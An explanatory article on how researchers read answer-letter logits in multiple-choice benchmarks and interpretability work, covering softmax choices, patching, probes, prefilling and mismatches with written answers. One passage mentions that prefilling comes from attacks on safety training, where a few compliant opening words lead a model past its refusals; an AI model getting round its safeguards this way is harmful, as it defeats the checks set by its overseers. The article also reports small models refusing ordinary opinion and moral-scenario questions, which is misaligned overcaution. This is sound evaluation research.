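# What answer-letter logits do and do not reveal about model reasoning

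## What are answer-letter logits, and why do researchers measure them?

Answer-letter logits are the scores a language model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where it has to answer a multiple-choice question. A language model predicts text one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Before each prediction, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. When the text is an exam question that stops where the answer letter belongs, the scores for the four letters show which option the model favours. Researchers can therefore measure the model's preference without waiting for a written reply or deciding whether that reply counts as correct.

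People who run benchmarks use answer-letter logits to grade models on tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its outputs from its internal states, trace the same logits backwards through the network. They often then draw conclusions about what a model knows and how it reasons. Whether four numbers can support these conclusions depends a good deal on how they arise.

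### From a question to four numbers

Take an invented question, laid out much as Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, laid out MMLU questions for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters:

```
Which of these planets has the shortest year?
(A) Mercury
(B) Venus
(C) Mars
(D) Neptune
Answer: (
```

The prompt deliberately ends with an open bracket. A model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list that may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for non-experts to run interpretability experiments. In Chinchilla's vocabulary, the bracket and the letter are separate tokens, so the natural next token after "(" is a bare letter. Lieberum and colleagues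 explain that without the bracket, the model would spread its prediction over several almost identical tokens.

Researchers can easily measure the wrong token. In some models the relevant token is the letter with a space in front of it, as Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, they had to drop the brackets, because a bracketed number would have become a single token. They then had to add up the probabilities of the digit, the digit with a colon and the number word.

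The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last step, the unembedding, multiplies each final vector by a matrix with one row for every item in the vocabulary to produce the logits. The model does this at every position in the prompt, so it also predicts what follows "shortest", but only the logits at the final bracket matter for the answer.

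Suppose the logits there are 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Suppose too that "The" gets 8, because the model has a habit of answering in full sentences ("The answer is A") and the bracket has failed to break it. Every other token scores so low that one can ignore it. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

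p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Researchers who care only about the letters often take the total over A, B, C and D alone. That is the restricted softmax, and it gives very different figures:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Share among the letters | Share with "The" included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.4 | 69.6% | 4.6% |
| B | 4 | 54.6 | 25.6% | 1.7% |
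| C | 2 | 7.4 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| D | 1 | 2.7 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| The | 8 | 2,981.0 | – | 93.3% |

A has about 70% of the probability among the four letters. Over the whole vocabulary it has under 5%, the four letters together have about 7%, and the model will almost certainly write "The". The letters rank in the same order in both columns, so choosing between the four-letter total and the whole-vocabulary total changes how confident the model appears, but not which letter wins or the model's accuracy on a test. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), for instance, instructs the model to reply with a letter only, then applies softmax to the four letter logits at the last position of the prompt. A top probability near 1 on that measure means that one letter is far ahead of the other three. The instruction makes it more likely that the model was about to write a letter,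 but the four-letter probabilities don't show whether it was.

How much the missing 93% matters is debatable. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, scores its models by the relative probabilities of the answer letters. It argues that these probabilities are meaningful if a model follows instructions reasonably well, even when the model would have started with filler such as "The answer is". That may be true, but the softmax does not guarantee it. A model that writes "The answer is" computes new letter scores three tokens later, from different preceding text, and these need not match the original scores.

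A model may split its probability for one answer between equivalent tokens, such as "A" and "a". In the planet example, if "b" has a logit of 4.8 and "a" has a logit of 0, "A" still has the highest single logit. But "B" and "b" together outweigh "A" and "a" (their exponentials sum to 176 and 149, respectively), so anyone who pools equivalent tokens will record B. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports many cases in which pooling changed the top answer. Pooling requires adding probabilities, as the paper does in its own illustration. The paper describes the procedure as summing logits, but that would multiply the probabilities.

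A logit difference is one logit minus another, so it doesn't depend on which other tokens are included in the total. Here the difference between A and B is 5 − 4 = 1, with or without "The", which means A is about 2.7 (e^1) times as likely as B in both columns. A single logit is much less informative. Adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves every probability unchanged, so A's 5 is high or low only relative to other logits.

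### Why the letter makes a convenient target

Researchers measure answer-letter logits partly because they are quick to obtain. The network produces them in one run, whereas a written answer needs a new run for every token. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives ease of evaluation as one reason multiple-choice questions are so common in benchmarks.

Interpretability researchers also measure answer-letter logits because their methods work best on single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that most techniques for finding a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that produces some behaviour, explain how the model came to produce one specific token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to analyse. Without options, a model might answer the planet question with "Mercury", "It's Mercury", or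 a paragraph about orbital periods, and researchers would have to decide which token carries the answer. With options in the prompt, the answer is the token "A", which researchers can check against an answer key and compare with the three wrong tokens.

The letter also suits a useful piece of arithmetic. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer contains a set of attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at one position. All these parts add their outputs to a running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers communicate by reading from it and writing to it. At the final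 bracket of the planet question, then,

final state = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

where the embedding is the vector the model started from. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads and one MLP each, so besides the embedding the sum has 5,200 terms.

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards. So one can put a single part's output through the unembedding and obtain that part's own contribution to each letter. There is one obstacle. Before the unembedding the model normalises the final state, in Chinchilla's case by dividing it by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of its overall size, and that size depends on all the parts at once. Lieberum and colleagues get round this by holding the RMS at the value it had in the actual run:

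contribution of a part = unembedding × output of the part / RMS

With the RMS fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's parts, and each contribution can be measured separately. They report that replacing one part's output usually changes the RMS only slightly, but warn that setting parts of the last few layers to zero may make the approximation fail, because those layers contribute most of the final RMS.

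If one head in the planet example contributes +1.5 to the difference between A's and B's logits, one MLP contributes +0.3 and everything else contributes −0.8, these add up to the difference of 1. Contributions to probabilities can't be added up this way, because the same change in a logit can change a probability by different amounts. If a part of the model adds 1 to A's logit, the difference between A and B always grows by 1, but A's probability rises from 70% to 86% among the letters and from under 5% to about 12% over the full vocabulary.

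The credit also depends on the choice of baseline. Lieberum and colleagues subtract the mean of the four letters' logits, which in the example is 3 and leaves A at +2, B at +1, C at −1 and D at −2. A part that raises all four logits equally then gets no credit. That suits their question of how the model tells the right option from the wrong ones, but it leaves out any parts that detect that the next token should be a letter. Indirect contributions also get no credit. If an early head passes a fact to a later head, and the later head uses it to raise a letter's logit, all the credit goes to the later head.

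### Reading internal states and changing them

Researchers need other tools to find out how the information reached the output. Lincroft and colleagues divide these tools into those that read an internal state, which show what a model represents, and those that alter one, which show what it uses. The division matters because a state can hold information that no later layer uses.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it may read from, compares them by dot product, converts the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted sum of what it reads. At the final bracket of the planet question, a head might put most of its weight on the letter A and raise A's logit, as the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla do. A head can read only from the current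 position and earlier ones, so the state at the label A cannot contain anything about the word "Mercury" that follows, while the state at the label D may already reflect the first three options. Attention weights show where a head reads, but not what information it takes from there or whether the answer depends on it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

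The logit lens applies the unembedding to a state from the middle of the network, as if that layer were the last. On the planet question it produces four letter scores for every layer, and a researcher might see B ahead at layer 15 and A ahead from layer 22 onwards. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses it to rank the four option tokens at each layer and calculate how accurate the model would be at that depth. However, a middle layer may not store information in the format that the unembedding reads, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but Barez and colleagues note that it may obscure intermediate steps because the correction is trained to match the model's final output. They also describe a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which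 estimates how a state tends to influence later outputs. It works best over a middle range of layers, about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If a model selects Mercury at layer 15 but links it to a letter only at layer 22, a lens trained on A, B, C and D won't show the choice until then. Even a clear reading shows only that the letter can be recovered from that layer's state, and later layers may overwrite it.

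Activation patching is the main way to test use. It replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and records what happens to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs: clean, corrupted and patched. Let the clean prompt be the planet question above. In the corrupted prompt Mercury and Venus change places, so the right letter is B, and the logits of A and B are now, say, 4 and 5. The difference between A and B has gone from +1 to −1. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, except that the experimenter overwrites one state, perhaps the residual stream at the final bracket after layer 20, with its value from the clean run. If the difference comes out at 0.6, then

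patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.6 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.8

An effect near 1 means that restoring this one state was enough to bring back the clean answer. An effect near 0 means only that it was not enough by itself, and the state may still be necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that when an output needs two parts together, restoring just one does nothing, although breaking either would do damage. To test whether a state was necessary, researchers have to patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This test can understate a head's importance, because a backup may take over when that head is knocked out. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

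Both papers favour the logit difference as the measure of a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda say it suits multiple-choice answers because it is unaffected by anything that raises all the candidates' logits equally, and Zhang and Nanda add that a probability can miss model components that work against the right answer. The logit difference has a known false positive, though. Because the corrupted run favours the wrong letter, a patch that merely breaks the model and flattens its logits will look like a partial recovery. In the planet example, a patch that removed any preference between the letters would leave a difference of 0 and give an effect of 0.5. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this.

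Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts, which limits what it can show about a model's knowledge. Mercury has the shortest year in both versions of the question, so a state that held only this fact would be the same in both runs, and swapping it would have no effect. The experiment therefore locates states that carry the letter or position of the right option. Locating the step that picks out the planet would require a different pair of prompts, for instance one where the second prompt asks for the longest year, but that also changes the correct letter.

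A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given piece of information from a model's internal states. One could collect the states at the final bracket for a few thousand questions and train a probe to predict the right option from them. If the probe succeeds even on questions where the model's top letter is wrong, then the right answer can be decoded from those states. This does not establish that the model knew the answer. Barez and colleagues give several reasons: the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the right answer, a powerful probe may compute the answer itself, and the later layers may never use the information the probe found.

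Researchers can partly guard against an overpowered probe by training the same probe on random labels and comparing the two accuracies. Only an intervention can address whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers can delete the direction the probe relies on from the model's states, or add it as a steering vector, and see whether the letter scores change. Even if deletion changes nothing, the model may still have used the information, because it may hold a second copy.

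### From a high score to a claim about reasoning

Say that A comes out on top for the planet question. A researcher might want to assert any of the following, and each takes some support that the ones above it do not provide:

1. A has the highest score of the four letters.
2. The model prefers Mercury to the other three options.
3. The model knows that Mercury has the shortest year.
4. The model reached its answer by the route that the internal analysis picked out.
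5. The model would answer Mercury if the question came without options.

The score is a plain measurement once researchers have decided which tokens to count. Treating a high score for the letter A as a choice of Mercury, the option it labels, assumes that the model has linked the two, which researchers call symbol binding, and that it doesn't favour the letter A or the first place in the list. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* points out that a wrong letter may come from a misunderstanding of the question, of the multiple-choice format, or of both. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla seems to have had trouble with the format. On MMLU it scored 26% by its letters, about what guessing would give, and 32% when Lieberum and colleagues scored it on the text of the options instead.

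A model can really prefer Mercury without knowing that it is the right answer. It might rule out Neptune for being so far from the sun and guess among the rest, or favour whichever option most resembles the right answers in its training data. Its letter scores could look the same as those of a model that knows the answer. Because the options are shown, the model only has to recognise the answer, which is often easier than recalling it.

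To support a claim about the route a model takes to an answer letter, researchers need to intervene on the model as well as take readings from it. The claim then holds for the kind of prompt they tested, and it is rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, so there may be other routes to the same letter.

Without options, the question contains no letter A for an attention head to attend to, so the parts of the network that find the right label and copy it would have nothing to copy. Findings about these parts carry over to free-form answers only to the extent that the two tasks share the earlier steps that select Mercury.

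## Do letter scores agree with other ways of reading the answer?

Researchers can read a model's answer to the planet question in at least three ways. They can take the letter with the highest score, calculate how likely the model is to produce each option's text ("Mercury", "Venus" and so on), or let the model reply and read what it writes. These methods often give different answers, though all three should give Mercury if the model favours it. *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) compared them and found a significant mismatch between the answers models write and the answers researchers infer from probabilities.

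If the model would have written a different answer from the one with the highest letter score, interpretability researchers who analyze the letter scores are explaining a choice the model was not going to make.

### Scoring the option text

To score an option's text, researchers feed it to the model after the question, token by token, and record the probability of each token given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text:

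P(option | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

Researchers still score the answer text instead of the letter. *JET* (2026), for instance, does this using each token's probability over the full vocabulary. The model doesn't have to link a text to a letter, which helps models that struggle with the multiple-choice format, such as the small Chinchilla.

Long options are at a disadvantage, though, since every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.05, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The long option scores 0.4⁴ = 0.026 and loses, even though each of its tokens is eight times as likely. Length normalisation replaces the product with the average log-probability per token. The short option then scores ln 0.05 = −3.0 and the long one ln 0.4 = −0.9, so the long one wins, but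 it isn't obvious which ranking is right.

According to *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), length normalisation had become standard by 2021, mainly because it gave better results. The paper suggests that it works because tokenisers tend to build vocabularies of about equally common tokens, so a phrase's length in tokens roughly measures its rarity. Dividing by length then partly compensates for rare phrasing.

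A correct option can also score too low because its phrasing is rare. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of the probability for the right idea goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", which can then score below "Puddle". They call this surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when the right option reads "U.S. of A."

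Their remedy is to divide by how likely the option was anyway:

corrected score = P(option | question) / P(option | generic lead-in)

The lead-in is a short string such as "? the answer is:", with no question before it. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the lead-in alone, while "Puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0001. After the question, "Puddle" is five times as likely as "Whirlpool bath". But the question makes "Whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely as it was after the lead-in alone, and "Puddle" only 10 times, so "Whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score.

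The correction gave the best or joint-best accuracy on most of the 16 test sets that Holtzman and colleagues used, for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It didn't win everywhere. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy on three of the tests was:

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
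| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Within each row, the model and questions are the same, but accuracy differs by 10 to 25 points depending on the scoring rule, and each rule gives the highest accuracy in one row. Option-text scoring therefore isn't a neutral standard for checking letter scores.

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings explained the low raw scores. They took questions such as "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", and reversed them, so that the model scored the same text, "the bar closed", after each option. This left no alternative wordings to compete with the scored text. In their worked example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" cut the option's probability by a factor of about 55 in the original format and made almost no difference in the reversed one, which is good evidence that wording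 matters. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main cause of the low scores, but the overall accuracies are less convincing evidence. Reversing the questions improved raw-probability accuracy for only four of the eight models and lowered it for three, including the largest.

There is a simple test for when competing wordings could have changed an answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that they cannot have done so if

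1 − (total probability of the listed options) < P(top option) − P(second option)

If "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Giving all of it to synonyms of "Puddle" would raise that option to 0.45, still below 0.55. The same inequality works for letters, but in the planet example A had 4.6% over the full vocabulary and B had 1.7%, with about 93% elsewhere, so it can't guarantee that A would stay ahead.

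Showing the options in the prompt largely removes the problem. With lettered options and one worked example, all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested put nearly 100% of their probability on the listed answers. With two examples, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of answers from the instruction-tuned models, which had been further trained to follow requests. But showing the options did not always raise accuracy. GPT-3 curie and OPT-30B, which were not instruction-tuned, did best when the prompt listed no options. Including the options mostly indicated which strings were acceptable, while including the question helped models pick the right one. For the strongest models, Holtzman's correction generally made results worse.

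More recent evidence also suggests that competing wordings matter less than they used to. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in mid-sized and large instruction-tuned models, the probability of a right answer is typically already concentrated on one wording. Competition between wordings is clearest in small models and in base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

### When the model writes something else

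Instruction tuning created a different problem, because models learned to hold a conversation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the top letter differed from the option the model chose in its written answer. They tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a set of survey questions of which they used 414 about public issues. They asked each OpinionQA question ten times with the options shuffled. To identify the choice in each written answer, they fine-tuned a Mistral model on hand-labelled replies, and this classifier agreed with the human labels 99% of the time.

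On OpinionQA, the highest-scoring letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama-2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the two differed on 51.4%, 35.3% and 13.2% of questions for the three Llama-2 models. The Mistral family's rates were 9% to 15%.

Wang and colleagues found several causes of disagreement. Some replies open with a phrase such as "Sure", so the first token isn't a letter. Others are refusals. Llama-2-7B refused up to about half of the opinion questions, and in MMLU it refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject. A refusal selects no option, but one of the four letters still has the highest score, so anyone who reads only the letter scores will record an answer that the model declined to give.

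The prompt can also make the letter scores disagree with the written answers. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B's highest-scoring letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers stayed much more evenly spread across the options. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

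A follow-up with a partly different team, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct and compared accuracy on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy by top letter | Accuracy by written answer | Questions on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
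| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Gemma got half the questions right in its written answers, but its letter scores barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. This is partly because Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter wasn't the first token. The Llama-2 models had a similar problem because they began with a space. When Wang and colleagues instead read the scores at the second or third token, where the letter appeared, the top letter became slightly more stable, though still less stable than the written answer.

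They measured stability by changing the question in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding typos or reordering the options, and checking whether the answer changed. Written answers were clearly more stable than letter scores for Gemma and both Llama-2 models, and about equally stable for Mistral. Models also favour particular letters, and where mismatch was above 50%, written answers showed less of this bias than letter scores that had been statistically corrected for it. *My Answer is C* counted refusal as an answer when measuring stability on opinion questions, so a model that refused every version of a question would have looked perfectly consistent.

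The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and even among them the mismatch rate varied from 9% to 66%. These rates are a poor guide to current models, though any model that begins its response with something other than an answer letter can have the same problem.

### The space before the letter

Even when a model is about to write a letter, researchers have to decide which token counts as that letter. Prompts usually end with "Answer:", and a space normally follows. Researchers can put the space in the prompt and score the bare letter "D", or end the prompt at the colon and score "D" with a space in front. In Llama 3.1 these are different tokens, numbers 35 and 423 in the vocabulary. Published work and standard evaluation software are split between the two methods.

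*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models, comparing scores for the bare letter with scores for the space and letter as one token. Including the space gave higher accuracy on MMLU for every model, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two. Most of the gains were small, such as Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 61.5% to 63.9%, but they were enough to change which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space included. On HellaSwag, Qwen's accuracy changed by over 11 points.

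A tokeniser that processes "Answer: D" as a whole joins the space to the letter, so a prompt that ends in a loose space gives the model an unusual sequence of tokens. The result is still slightly surprising, because the options are labelled with bare letters and a model might be expected to copy the token it has just seen. The choice of token also affected how far the probabilities could be trusted. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 7.4 points to 1.7 when the space was part of the letter token. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the difference in accuracy between the two choices shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

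A space can cause a more serious error than this. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined a prompt that asks a model to rate a text from 1 to 5 and ends at a colon with no space after it. At that position, Qwen3-4B gave the five ratings a combined probability of about 0.00001. Adding a space in front of each rating raised this to 0.994 but made the ratings impossible to tell apart. The tokeniser splits a space and a digit into two tokens, so all five ratings now began with the same token. Every rating would have received the same score, which was the probability of a space.

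### Beginning the answer for the model

When models open with the wrong words, researchers can write the opening themselves, which is called prefilling. They insert a phrase at the start of the model's reply, as though the model had written it, and read the letter scores at the next token. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, where a few compliant words at the start of a reply can lead a model to continue with something it would otherwise refuse to write.

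Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" on eight models and 14 benchmarks. They first checked how often the model's most likely next token, out of the whole vocabulary, was a valid letter. On MMLU the results were:

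| Model | Valid letter, no prefill | Valid letter, with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Prefilling fixed the problem almost completely for Llama but left most of it in place for Phi-4. On one benchmark, Social IQa, it made Mistral-Nemo slightly less likely to produce a letter.

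The prefill also improved accuracy by restricted softmax, on average, for all eight models. Gemma-2-9B gained most, going from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU, while Qwen-2-7B went from 68.9% to 69.1%. Without the prefill, Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a letter on under 10% of MMLU questions, yet its highest-scoring letter was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% with the prefill. Its letter scores therefore carried a good deal of information about the answer even when it was about to write something else, and much more than Gemma-2-9B's did.

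Asking for a letter is less reliable than prefilling. When Cappelletti and colleagues added an instruction to answer only with one of the options, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose to 70.2%, nearly as high as with the prefill. But the same instruction cut Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, and on ARC-Easy it lowered the scores of six of the eight models, mostly by 11 to 20 points. Prefilling sometimes failed too, but less often. It lowered Gemma-7B's score from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making.

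Prefilling also helps when a reply would otherwise start with a letter that isn't meant as an answer. A reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" has "A" as its first token, so a researcher who looks only at that token will record the wrong option. If the reply is prefilled with "my answer is:", an "A" that comes next is much more likely to be a label.

Cappelletti and colleagues compared prefilled letter scores with the answers models wrote freely on three benchmarks, using other models to extract the chosen option from each written answer. The prefilled scores came closer to the accuracy of the written answers than ordinary letter scores did, and sometimes exceeded it. But two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual questions. In *My Answer is C*, the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 51.2% by letter and 52.0% by text, yet the two readings gave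 different answers to 15.1% of the questions. Similar averages are therefore not enough for an interpretability researcher tracing one answer, who needs the readings to agree on that question.

Prefilling changes the behaviour under study because the model cannot open with a refusal, a caveat or any working. This makes the measurement cleaner if the aim is to find out which planet a model favours when it has to answer at once. But if the aim is to find out what a model tells users who ask about abortion or gun control, and the model usually declines to say, the prefilled letter represents a reply that those users would rarely see.

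Guo and colleagues tested what a prefill does and doesn't fix. They gave a model a short note about a passage, together with a multiple-choice question on that passage. The model had to forecast how many out of a hundred readers with only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question included an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models tended to follow that instruction first. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability that rounds to 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. A softmax restricted to those numbers still produced a well-formed forecast.

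That forecast did no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues scored it by AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The average across three Qwen3 models was 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. After the researchers prefilled "Out of 100 such readers, about", the five numbers held most of the probability and the AUC rose to 0.62. That is still a weak signal, and a constant forecast of 50% would have done slightly better on squared error.

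Two of the paper's other results show that the total probability on the permitted answers is not a reliable guide to whether their scores are useful. Deleting the quoted question's instruction, without any prefill, gave the numbers over 99.9% of the probability on the Qwen3 models, but the forecasts ranked successes less well than with the prefill, by 0.05 AUC on average over four models. The second result concerns lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates a model's confidence by prompting it to judge whether an answer is true and taking the probability of the word "True". On MMLU the Qwen3 models would have written a letter instead, and "True" and "False" together typically had less than a billionth of the probability. The library's score did no better than chance, but comparing "True" with "False" at the same position gave an AUC of 0.66, and 0.86 on a trivia test.

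A low total probability on the permitted answers therefore suggests that the model is doing something else, but it doesn't prove that the scores are uninformative. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring that total, checking which token is most likely, letting the model continue from that token, and making sure the options start with different tokens. If a prefill is needed, these checks have to be repeated after adding it. Even then, the scores have to be compared with whatever one wants to predict to find out whether they track it.

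In their experiment, forecasts taken from the models' written replies ranked successes less well than the prefilled scores did, by 0.08 AUC on average, so the written reply was no better as a standard. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Small differences between passages can show up in the probabilities but disappear when the model has to give one number.

### Same accuracy, different conclusions

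The gap in accuracy can close with larger models that follow the format. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) compared the letter a model generated with its most probable letter on 100 fables from *MORABLES*, a benchmark in which models pick the moral of a fable from five options. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by generated letter and 71.0% by probability, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

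This comparison is narrow, however, because the "written answer" was only the first generated token, sampled in proportion to its probability. If the models had always written the most likely token, the two readings would have been identical whenever that token was a letter. The result shows that sampling a letter instead of taking the most likely one makes little difference to accuracy, but not which answers the models would have given if they had written a paragraph.

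Researchers also use letter scores to measure whether a change to the prompt has an effect, but letter scores and written answers can point in opposite directions. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked six open models to choose between candidates with short profiles, then to name one they had rejected and the fact missing from its profile. For example, a model might reject a film because its profile doesn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact, or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to the profile of either the rejected candidate or one the model hadn't mentioned. After each edit, he recorded the model's written choice and the probability it gave each letter when forced to answer in one token.

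Written choices and letter probabilities agreed on the direction of the effect in all six comparisons he made between relevant and irrelevant sentences in the same profile. They disagreed in four of the six comparisons between the same kind of sentence in different profiles. The clearest disagreement involved the irrelevant sentence in the six-candidate version. On 36 questions, the model switched to the edited candidate only if the sentence was in the profile of the rival it had named, while on 9 it switched only if the sentence was in the other profile. Editing the named rival's profile therefore changed the written choice much more often. Yet the edit raised the named rival's letter probability by 2.6 percentage points less than it raised the other candidate's, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

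Rastogi tested three explanations for the discrepancy, but its cause is still unknown. The named rival started with a higher probability, so it might have had less room to rise, but adjusting for this made the discrepancy bigger. The margin over the best competitor might matter more than the raw probability, but the two measures agreed. The discrepancy also didn't come from a few large changes outweighing many small ones. One complication is that the letter scores and the other reading of the answers didn't cover the same questions, because one model often failed to place every candidate's letter among its most likely tokens. A reasoning model never placed them all there in 425 attempts, because it opened every reply with a block of reasoning.

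The study also found that small changes in how the model is asked for the letter can affect the scores. An early version put the request in a separate user message instead of adding it to the existing one. On the one model for which Rastogi kept both sets of results, the edited candidate's probability differed between the two versions by a factor of ten or more in over a third of cases.

But letter scores and written answers sometimes disagree only because the written answer was extracted incorrectly. In 17.1% of the replies that Rastogi could check, his first extraction program returned the option that the model had just rejected. For example, a reply might open with E and then explain why it ruled out A, and the program would record A. With that error left in, six of the study's twelve main comparisons would have been statistically significant instead of four. *My Answer is C* needed a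 specially trained classifier because simple string matching identified the chosen option correctly in only 55% of its replies.

### Which models reveal their probabilities

All of these comparisons need access to token probabilities. Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute every logit. Companies that offer a model only through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies, decide what to return, so *Mind the Gap* tested only open-weight models. In 2025, according to Marcuzzo and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the answer letters. They could not get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The makers of these models have since released newer ones, so these results don't show what current commercial models return. The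 restriction to 20 tokens was still common in August 2026, when *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) described it as a widely adopted convention.

A list of the 20 most likely tokens is enough to show what the model was about to write, but it may not include every answer letter. Researchers then have to estimate the probabilities of any missing letters. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses letter probabilities to simulate survey answers from different countries. It divides the probability left over from the 20 tokens equally among the missing letters, but gives none of them more than the least likely letter on the list. Suppose A has 0.60, B has 0.25, the other 18 tokens have 0.13 in total, and C and D are missing. The remaining 0.02 gives C and D 0.01 each. But neither can be more likely than the twentieth token, which can have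 at most the average of those 18 tokens, 0.13 / 18, or about 0.007. The estimates for C and D are therefore too high, and the true values could be far smaller. This doesn't change which letter is most likely, but it does affect the estimate of how many simulated respondents would choose C.

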